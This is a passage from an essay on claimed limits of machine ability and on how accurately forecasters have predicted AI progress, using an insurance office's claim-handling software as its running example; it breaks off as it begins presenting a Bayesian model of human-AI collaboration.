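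Narayanan also points out that computer vision used to be a standard example of a task that was easy for people and hard for machines. Object recognition then improved sharply in about 2012. Researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but they had not yet thought of running them on graphics chips. Narayanan thinks people who now take comfort in the difficulty of robotics are making the same mistake. Erdil makes the more modest claim that how hard a task is for people is at best weakly related to how hard it is for AI. That is enough to defeat the original argument, but it doesn't support a forecast in either direction.

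### Assuming that somebody must write the rules

A more serious argument concerns how people program computers:

- To make a computer do a task, a programmer must write down the steps.
- Nobody can write down the steps of recognising a face or judging a situation.
- So no computer can do these things.

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an early argument of this kind. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, hired him to assess its AI programme under Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, and he decided that they were on completely the wrong track (Brey, 2001). In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that attempts to analyse intelligent behaviour for a digital computer left out three human abilities: staying dimly aware of what lies at the edge of attention, telling what is essential in a situation from what is incidental, and tolerating ambiguity. He divided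 intelligent activity into four types and argued that two of them depended on these abilities. He said progress on those two would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing prototype was the human brain.

Dreyfus had a good case against the programs of his day. Wollowski's course slides, *Alchemy and AI* (2024), list the four fields in which Dreyfus saw stagnation: game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Wollowski judges that systems based on neural networks now outperform people in all of them except problem solving, and the mathematics results of 2026 weaken that exception. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers give it examples, and an automatic procedure changes the values until the outputs are good enough, so nobody has to write down how to recognise a face.

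The argument fails because it assumes that a programmer must write down the steps. Its other premise has held up well, since people still can't state the rules by which they recognise faces. Dreyfus was arguably right that researchers would not succeed by writing rules, but wrong to expect that they would need a different sort of computer, since neural networks run on digital ones.

His opponents had also committed themselves to one method. Newell and Simon saw both minds and computers as systems that manipulate symbols, and they thought symbol manipulation was necessary and sufficient for intelligence. According to *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (2023), the successes of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, have undermined the evidence that it is sufficient and could overturn the claim that it is necessary. Learning was already a known alternative.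 Dreyfus and Dreyfus later described a rival school that had relied on statistics and learning where Newell and Simon relied on logic. Turing had also proposed building a machine that learned as a child does, and he expected its teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what was happening inside it.

Economists know a similar argument as Polanyi's paradox, after Michael Polanyi's remark in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, used it to explain why computers had taken over so much clerical work and so little cleaning or management. He had used the same reasoning in 2003 to separate routine tasks from non-routine ones. His 2014 examples of tasks that nobody could spell out included breaking an egg over a bowl and writing a persuasive paragraph. He thought the paradox also accounted for Moravec's observation, because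 people invented logic and arithmetic as explicit procedures, which a programmer can copy, whereas nobody designed walking.

Autor saw that machine learning might get around the problem, and he used chairs to show how. A programmer who defines a chair as having legs, arms, a seat and a back will miss many chairs, but a looser definition lets in tables. A learning program needs no definition, because it infers from thousands of labelled pictures which features make an object likely to be a chair. Autor doubted that this would be enough. A chair is made for sitting on, and a program that uses only appearance might classify a traffic cone as one. He also recalled that IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson had answered "Toronto" to a question about American cities. He reported that computer scientists disagreed about how far learning would go, and he thought tasks requiring judgment and common sense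 remained immensely hard to automate.

This was a reasonable view in 2014, but by then Polanyi's paradox was no longer an argument that a machine could not do such tasks. It explained why one method had failed. Whether the other method would succeed was a question about data, computing power and how well the programs generalised, and Polanyi's remark has no bearing on those. (Autor noted with some amusement that learning programs cannot tell their programmers why they do what they do, either.)

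### Taking one failed test as a limit of the whole approach

When a language model fails a test of some ability, we can conclude that it lacks the ability only if nothing else caused the failure. To extend that conclusion to all such models, we must also assume that other models, including future ones, resemble the one tested. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, concentrate on the first condition. They distinguish performance, which is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard on a given occasion, from competence, which is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A nervous student, for example, may fail an exam on a subject she knows. Psychologists routinely allow for this with people, but Millière and Rathkopf say that researchers seldom do so with language models.

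Lakretz and colleagues compared people and language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, where a verb has to agree with a noun much earlier in the sentence. People did better, but they had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the models' prompts. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

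A model can also fail because it has too little computation. Many models do much better when they write out intermediate steps before answering. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as often as the user allows. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about somebody who put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions its top answer was "jars", and after more repetitions, with no retraining, it was "glow sticks".

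Anyone determined to defend a model could excuse any failure in this way, and some cases are hard to settle. Language models did well on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but less well when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly unless they could run code. Whether the failure counts against the models depends on whether coping with an unfamiliar order is part of reasoning by analogy. Millière and Rathkopf want researchers to resolve such disputes by running better-matched experiments and examining the mechanisms inside the model.

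A planner has less need to settle what a model could do under ideal conditions, because she has to plan around how it performs in the office. It matters more to her that this performance can change without a new model. If the insurance manager's software offered to pay two bad claims because nobody had given it the policy wording, the limit she found might disappear as soon as somebody attached the file. She also needs to compare those two mistakes with the number of bad claims her clerks let through, or she may overrate the clerks. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for measuring other minds against an inflated idea of human ability.

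Success on a single test is no more conclusive than failure, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns. A model may have seen the questions in training, much as a student may pass by cheating.

### Assuming that a task needs the faculty people use for it

Hofstadter thought that beating every chess player would take general intelligence, and Frey and Osborne thought that persuasion depended on reading emotions. Both arguments have the same form:

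- People use a certain faculty to do the task.
- Machines lack that faculty.
- So machines cannot do the task.

The failed arguments held that a machine could not do a task because it lacked some ability people use for it. They assumed, without saying so, that no other method would work, and that assumption was false. Deep Blue played chess by searching through moves, and the AI systems that beat human debaters appear to have done so largely by making a great many claims.

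Some people dismiss a machine's success because it used an unfamiliar method. Millière and Rathkopf call this "mechanistic chauvinism". They imagine a network that adds numbers by a procedure no person uses. If the procedure works on numbers the network has never seen, they argue, the network can add. A program that only looks up memorised sums cannot, because it fails on new ones. On this view, competence depends on how widely a method works, not on how closely it resembles human thought. Knowing that a machine lacks a human faculty is still useful, because it suggests where to look for failures, like the one that let an amateur beat a Go program.

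Engineers can also change the task so that it no longer needs the faculty. Autor observed that robots installed windscreens in car factories, while repair firms still sent technicians to replace broken ones. The repair called for more adaptability than any robot had, but on an assembly line every car arrives in the same position. Cars also depend on changed surroundings, since they are nearly useless until people level and pave the ground. Even a sound argument that a machine could never do a job as people do it doesn't rule out reorganising the job so that a machine can do it.

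### The AI effect

When a machine succeeds at something that people thought required intelligence, they often decide that it never did, a reaction known as the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck described a paradox in which other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems. Hofstadter quoted a popular definition of AI in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as whatever hasn't been done yet. Turing had noticed a related reaction in 1950. His critics were little impressed by descriptions of how a machine might do one of the supposedly impossible things, because any mechanical method struck them as "really rather base".

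If intelligence means whatever machines cannot yet do, then machines are by definition not intelligent. But that claim is useless for planning, because it gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at any particular task.

Still, people are sometimes right to change their minds about what a task tests. Chess seemed a good test of general intelligence because people who excel at it can generally do many other things well. Deep Blue's win in 1997 showed that a machine could excel at chess without those other abilities, so it was reasonable to stop using chess as the test. It is easier to believe that a critic is learning and not just retreating if she names the next test in advance and accepts the result. But changing the test doesn't change what the machine can do, and a clerk's job is no safer because the work turns out not to require intelligence.

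### Doing a task and understanding it

In 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of surgery, said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks, since the only way to find out would be to be that person. He said that examiners find out whether a student understands a poem by asking questions, and that Jefferson would probably not call it a trick if a machine answered as well as a good student. Turing did not deny that consciousness was mysterious, but he thought that people could decide whether a machine would pass his test without solving the mystery first.

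The philosopher John Searle presented a sharper version of the objection in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. The man receives questions in Chinese, matches the symbols against the rules, and passes out answers that a Chinese speaker would take for a fluent person's, but he understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to make a computer understand anything, because the computer does only what the man does. The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. *Null Dynamical State Models of Human Cognitive Dysfunction* (2017) describes defenders of this reply as blaming a failure of human intuition about what such programs can achieve.

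Searle's argument assumes that the machine performs perfectly, so no performance can refute it, and it gives no reason to expect a machine to perform badly. Some followers of Dreyfus's philosophy now take a similar position. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) accepts that deep learning avoids the problem Dreyfus found in rule-based programs. It still objects that a network calculates what is relevant without caring about it, but that could be true even of a network that never makes a mistake.

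Confusion arises when people use a claim about understanding to support one about performance. "The software doesn't really understand a claim, so it will misjudge claims" needs the further premise that only understanding can produce good judgments, and that is the argument from human faculties over again. The reverse inference is no better, because a high score on a test of empathy does not show that a machine feels anything. (Whether people want a person in a role regardless, or need someone to hold accountable, is a different matter from either.)

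### "Every limit has fallen, so every limit will"

Concluding from these many failures that no limit will last would also be generalising from a selected sample, such as the five failed claims in the previous section, much like the generalisation Turing criticised. People are also more likely to remember a limit that fell than one that held, because there is no event to remember when a limit holds. Narayanan's examples of tasks that remain hard for everyone, such as predicting share prices, rarely appear on lists of things that machines would supposedly never do.

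Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, but admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated from this that sixty people might produce a program to pass his test in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

A stronger argument for optimism is that people already do these tasks and people are physical systems, so at least one kind of physical system can do them. This argument doesn't depend on counting past successes. However, it covers only what people can already do, and it leaves open whether a digital computer could do the same. It also gives no estimate of when a machine might do these tasks or how much that would cost.

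### What an argument for a lasting limit would need

To show that a limit will last, someone has to identify a condition that any machine would have to meet to do the task, however it was built, and show that no machine will meet it during the period in question. To conclude that people should therefore do the task, they must also show that people can do it.

The best examples of limits on computers come from mathematics. Turing proved that even a computer with unlimited storage will fail on some yes-or-no questions, including questions about whether another machine will ever answer "yes". His proof covers every digital computer anyone could build, which the arguments from disabilities never did. But Turing pointed out that nobody had proved that people are free of such limits. Narayanan adds that thousands of problems are "NP-complete", which gives strong mathematical reasons to think they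 will always be hard for AI. One example is deciding whether any round trip through a long list of towns is shorter than a given distance. No known method stays fast in every case as the list grows, although nobody has proved that there isn't one. However, a delivery firm can usually manage with a nearly shortest route, and computers are already good at finding those.

Physical limits are just as firm. No signal travels faster than light, so neither a machine nor a person can react to an event 10,000 kilometres away in less than about 33 milliseconds.

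A machine may also lack information that people have. Turing thought one argument of this type, based on telepathy, was quite strong. He believed the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, and imagined a telepath who could name the suit of a hidden playing card 130 times in 400, while a computer could only guess and might get 104. The argument has a suitable form, because it identifies information that people can get and machines cannot, but the evidence for telepathy did not hold up.

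Narayanan suggests more ordinary limits, which come from a lack of information. AI may be unable to become superhuman at medicine quickly, because it has only existing medical knowledge, and the gaps in that knowledge hold doctors back too. He also suspects that AI will not master legal argument as it mastered chess, because a program cannot write millions of arguments and find out immediately and reliably which were good. This lack of feedback would slow progress but may not prevent it. Persuasion is just as hard to mark quickly and reliably at that scale, yet commercial AI systems have beaten champion debaters.

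The software in the insurance office may also have been limited by a lack of information. An experienced clerk who doubts a claim can phone the garage that repaired the car, while the software in the trial may have had only the claimant's letter. If so, the manager has a much better reason for keeping the clerks than "the software cannot judge", and that reason will hold until somebody gives the software access to the garage's records.

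## How well have forecasters judged which limits would fall and when?

The arguments in the previous section seldom gave dates, but the insurance manager needs a date for her three-year arrangement. Researchers have collected dated forecasts of particular AI abilities since about 2016, and enough of those dates have passed to check some of the forecasts.

### Progress that came sooner than forecast

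In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. He asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first year's forecasts with the results.

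| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from mathematics contests) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, school to postgraduate level) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising what happens in a video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising pictures that someone has altered to mislead the program) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90 per cent confidence ranges. When they made their predictions, the best system solved 6.9 per cent of MATH, and they expected no system to pass 50 per cent until 2025. Google's Minerva model passed that mark in June 2022. Steinhardt had thought even the 2025 forecast startlingly high, and at least one person had told his group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

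The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the average payout was about $20 a question. The website also limited how wide a range they could give. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and an interest in AI, which faced no such limit. Minerva's score in 2022 was already near the top quarter of the range that Samotsvety gave for 2026. One reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that the best score on Lambada, an earlier language test, had risen from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year of the test's release, a precedent that might have helped the forecasters. The size of the error was also partly due to timing, because Google published its result on the day the forecasts fell due.

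Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for the following year and did much better. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6 per cent, slightly below the middle of his range, and the MMLU score was somewhat above the middle. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), he ranked his forecasts about level with those of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and above those of the Hypermind forecasters, who had again given the MMLU result far too low a probability. He suspected that experts forecast better when they write down numbers than when they talk casually. That is plausible, but he had results for only two questions, and he made these forecasts just after a large, well-publicised surprise.

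The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022 with 169 participants, some of them experts in the subjects concerned and others "superforecasters", generalists with strong records on other questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, published by the institute, covers the 38 of the exercise's 172 questions that have since been settled, including four about AI test results. On these four, the superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent. Both groups were most surprised by the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent.

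Anyone who gives many events a 10 per cent chance should expect some of them to happen, and these four were not independent, because better language models contributed to all of them. The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, so they did not simply underrate technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

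Across all 38 questions, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions suited those rules because they asked about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

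The Forecasting Research Institute's next panel also underestimated AI progress. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the institute asked experts to predict the best AI score in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14 per cent, rising to 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, roughly five years ahead of the median forecast.

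The experts' forecast in that comparison was too low by only about three programming problems on one small test. A reader noted that the hard section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the forecast of 14 per cent amounted to about two. Earlier models had solved three different problems between them, although none had solved more than one.

AI systems may soon make such forecasts. In 2022 Steinhardt noted that they were significantly worse than people at predicting events, and wondered whether they would improve as quickly as they had at mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the gap has probably closed, at least on the institute's own test.

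### Progress that came later

Herbert Simon, whose research programme Dreyfus had attacked, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They were right that it would happen, but it took almost forty years.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology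 staff by 55 per cent since Hinton's forecast, to more than 400.

Hinton told the newspaper that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. But his advice was about training people for a whole job. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. She also describes programs that did well on test images but worse on scans from hospitals that were not in their training data. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so following Hinton's advice would have left hospitals short of new specialists from about 2021.

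Even people who follow AI closely have erred in both directions within a short period. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lowered its author's estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because the unusually fast progress the author had thought quite plausible for 2025 had not occurred. A later post on the same blog, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, revised expectations in the opposite direction, because two new models had performed well above expectations and their successors had done so again.

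Forecasters do not necessarily underestimate how fast AI will improve. A review of Metaculus forecasts published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, cites a 2021 analysis of 64 settled questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected progress too soon. The best-known underestimates of AI progress date from after 2021, and most of them concern language models.

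### The milestones of the 2016 survey

The fairest test would be a long list of tasks chosen before anyone knew the outcomes. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) came close in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. In May and June 2016, they surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences about when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to.

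Levermore (2023) checked the list six and a half years later. He judged that AI had met ten of the milestones, whereas the researchers' probabilities implied about nine. He also calculated the forecasts' Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability given to an event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected every task to take 50 per cent longer, and worse still if they had expected each to take a third less time. Shuffling their dates among the tasks worsened the score to 0.31, so they knew something about which abilities would come first.

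The researchers got the overall pace about right, but their score of 0.21 is not far below what they would have scored by answering 50 per cent every time. Levermore also had to use his own judgement to decide which milestones had been met. He thought the true number might be anywhere from seven to fifteen, and he did not count the high-school history essay, although ChatGPT had been available for three months.

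The forecast dates for particular tasks were much less accurate than the forecast total. Each forecast in the table below is the date by which the 2016 respondents, taken together, gave AI a 50% chance of success.

| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | Not met by February 2023, in Levermore's judgement |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Met by February 2023 |
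| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not met by February 2023 |
| Write clear code for simple algorithms from a description and examples | 2024 | Met by February 2023 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | 2028 | Very probably met by April 2026 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | Apparently met by November 2025 |

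The evidence on running comes from a half-marathon rather than the survey's 5 km race. According to AP's *Humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing* (2026), a robot built by the phone maker Honor finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, while the human record was about 57 minutes. At its average pace, the robot would have covered 5 km in just under 12 minutes, faster than any human has run it. CBS News' *Humanoid robot beats human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) notes that the robots raced separately from the human runners, so nobody has yet held the exact contest the survey described.

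The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, on which the best human entrant scored 90. The company ran the test itself, about a year after the contest, so the result is weaker than a win under exam conditions. Still, the Putnam forecast was probably more than twenty years too late, while the Angry Birds forecast was at least three years too early. Large errors in opposite directions can offset each other and leave the total close to the forecast, in this case ten when about nine was expected.

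*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of repeating the survey with 2,778 researchers in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. In one year, forecasts for 21 of the 32 tasks had moved earlier and 11 had moved later, with an average shift of only one year. The date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved much further, from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by only one year in the previous six years.

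When Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation that machines would be among the last to take over, respondents most often named one in the "computer and mathematical" category, which includes their own. Three years later, AI systems had earned gold-standard scores in mathematics contests and were writing a great deal of software. The respondents may have been thinking of the hardest parts of such jobs, but people also tend to know the difficulties of their own work better than those of other people's work.

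The answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded. Some respondents gave the year by which they saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, which implied an even chance after 34 years. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2047 to 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The insurance manager would probably ask an expert how likely it is that, within three years, software will judge claims well. If she also asks in which year the chance will reach one half, she can check whether the two answers agree.

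### Why totals are steadier than particular abilities

Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, combines the results of several dozen tests into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assumes that each model has an ability C, and that each test has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The model's expected score on the test is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI chooses the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. Since 2024 the highest value of the index has risen fairly steadily, by about 15 points a year.

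Scores on single tests have been much less regular than the Capabilities Index. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into small game-like worlds without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 per cent. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software through which a model sees the game and makes its moves. At its usual rate, the Capabilities Index would rise by seven or eight points in six months.

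Under this formula, steady improvement can produce a sudden jump in the score. Suppose a model starts far below the level of the test, with a(C − D) at −4, and its ability grows steadily, raising that value in equal steps of 2. The expected score goes from 2 per cent to 12, then to 50, then to 88. Somebody watching only the score would see almost no progress, then a leap. Developers may also work on a test once it becomes well known, which makes the leap steeper.

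To predict the leap, a forecaster needs to know how difficult the test is on the same scale as the models' ability. This is hard to estimate while every model scores close to zero, because a test that is slightly too hard produces almost the same results as one that is far too hard. The index is also steady partly because it is roughly an average, so early and late arrivals offset each other. A manager who trusts the trend can expect AI to do much more in three years, but she can't predict from it whether AI will be able to judge claims.

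### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers have had a similar argument about the effects of training larger models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected many tasks, including arithmetic, on which models scored no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. They concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If they are right, planners might get no warning before a model gains a new ability.

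Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how the answers were marked. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p. If the marker accepts only a perfect answer, the model's score is p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 3 to 33 to 77 per cent. If each correct digit earns credit, the same improvement looks gradual.

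"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines whether abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow are a product of how they are measured. The jumps in GPT-3 models' arithmetic scores mostly disappeared when answers received partial credit. In a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities showed up under just two measures, neither of which gives partial credit. Choosing a suitably strict measure also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks.

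This is good evidence that progress inside the models is often smoother than the scores suggest. However, people who use the models often need the whole answer to be right. A letter that offers a claimant £48,200 instead of £18,200 is useless to an insurance office, even though four of the five digits are correct. For the office, a sharp rise in the number of fully correct letters would be real whatever caused it. Schaeffer and colleagues' result is still useful in practice, because a manager who tracks a finer measure than success or failure may see the rise coming.

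Later work has made such predictions possible in some cases. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes using much smaller models to predict GPT-4's success on part of a programming test. It also describes a reasoning task on which larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied about 100 publicly available models and found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which they could fit using weaker models alone. But Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed earlier results and found that task performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases.

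All these methods need an existing test and a family of models built in much the same way. A forecaster cannot use them to predict when somebody will train the next model or what new technique it will use. Steinhardt found this problem when he reviewed his reasoning about MATH. He had correctly expected gains from larger models and better step-by-step working. But he had forgotten that developers would also train the larger models on more data, and he had not considered that a new record-holder might use *less* specialised mathematical training than the old one. His forecast was close partly because these omissions offset each other.

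### Why "can do it" has no single date

Forecasters also have to decide what counts as being able to do a task. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, that take from a few seconds to many hours. They then have the AI attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a person needs:

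chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the time horizon at 50 per cent success, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original set of tasks, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, which implies a k of about 0.58. On the same curve, the horizon at 90 per cent would be about seven minutes.

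One person may say that Opus 4.5 could do half a day's work and another that it could do less than half an hour's, and both may be reading the same measurements correctly. The figures are also imprecise. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for the longer estimate ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, because the test set contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

The gap between the success rates implies a delay. Redwood Research estimates that the 50 per cent horizon doubled roughly every three and a half months in 2025. If the 80 per cent horizon grows at the same rate, it will take about a year to go from 27 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes. A firm that needs 80 per cent reliability on a task would have to wait about a year after AI first managed it half the time, and about a year and a half if it needs 90 per cent.

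Whether a limit has fallen also depends on which tools the test allows. In August 2023, soon after the official best MATH score stood at 69.6 per cent, researchers reported 84.3 per cent with a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Steinhardt's contest did not count such results, because contestants in the original competitions had no calculators and a program can often find an answer by trying every possibility. That rule is sensible for a test of mathematical reasoning, but an engineer who just wants the answer would have no reason to exclude these tools.

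Forecasters have underestimated time horizons too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents predicted the longest 80 per cent time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

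The same experts saw an even chance of an eight-hour horizon at 80 per cent success by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Even if the horizon doubled only once a year from May 2026, it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The experts must therefore have expected a marked slowdown or doubted that the trend would hold for longer tasks. They may be right, but the forecasters in the 2022 tournament struggled to predict more accurately than a trend line.

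### From test scores to usable work

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor give the fullest account of why high scores need not mean rapid change. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that inventing better methods, developing products that use them, and spreading those products through the economy each happen at a different pace. Factory owners took decades to benefit much from electric motors because they first had to rearrange their buildings and the work inside them.

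Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that tests tend to measure the parts of a job that are easiest to measure. A model that passes the bar exam can answer many legal questions correctly, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slow where mistakes are dangerous, because firms and regulators want evidence from real use before they rely on a system. Radiology and driverless cars both fit this account well.

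Test designers usually need a quick and cheap way to mark answers, so their tests include few tasks whose answers are slow or expensive to judge. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model released that year, 18 tasks from real open-source software projects. Its code passed the automated tests 38 per cent of the time, but reviewers found none of it ready to use as it stood. It typically lacked documentation, had too few tests or was untidy. Later models are far stronger, but automated tests still cannot detect faults they do not check for.

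The gap should be smallest where users can check the work as easily as a test can. Redwood Research found this in software, reporting in a post that AI systems can now often complete very large programming tasks if the results are easy to verify and the task needs few new ideas. The gap should be larger for insurance claims, because a bad decision to pay may not come to light for months, if ever.

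Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if AI's abilities grow quickly, institutions limit how quickly those abilities change the world. The evidence from hospitals and roads supports them. But their argument is less reassuring for an organisation that has already adopted AI. The insurance office has bought the software, connected it to its correspondence and rebuilt its clerks' jobs around it, so a version that judges claims better could arrive as a routine update.

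## When does a person working with an AI stop doing better than the AI alone?

Suppose such an update arrives, and the insurance office's software now judges claims about as well as an experienced clerk. The clerks still check every letter, and they make fewer mistakes with the software than they used to make without it. This improvement is only augmentation, and it doesn't prove that the checking is worthwhile, because the clerks could still be spoiling more letters than they fix. To justify the checking by its results, the manager needs complementarity, which means the checked letters must also be better than the unchecked ones.

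As AI improves, it gets harder for a person working with it to do better than the AI alone. The automation threshold is the level of ability above which the AI alone does better than a person using it. It depends a good deal on how much of the AI's information the person already has, and on whether she accounts for the overlap.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how much a second opinion can help. One person in a thousand has a certain disease. A doctor flags 70 per cent of the people who have it and 1 per cent of those who don't, and an AI has the same rates. With only one opinion, a flagged patient has a 6.5 per cent chance of having the disease, because there are so many more healthy people than sick ones. If the doctor and the AI make their mistakes independently and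 both flag the patient, the chance rises to 83.1 per cent.

Now suppose the doctor and the AI rely on the same blurred X-ray and always flag the same patients. The second flag adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5 per cent. A doctor who takes the AI's agreement as independent confirmation will think it is 83 per cent. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and experiments have found it in financial decisions and simpler estimation tasks.

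### The model and its automation threshold

Amin and colleagues build their model around this mistake. A person and an AI each estimate the same unknown quantity, which in the insurance office might be the true cost of repairing a car. The model measures the quality of information by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the errors, so a higher precision means smaller errors. It has four ingredients:

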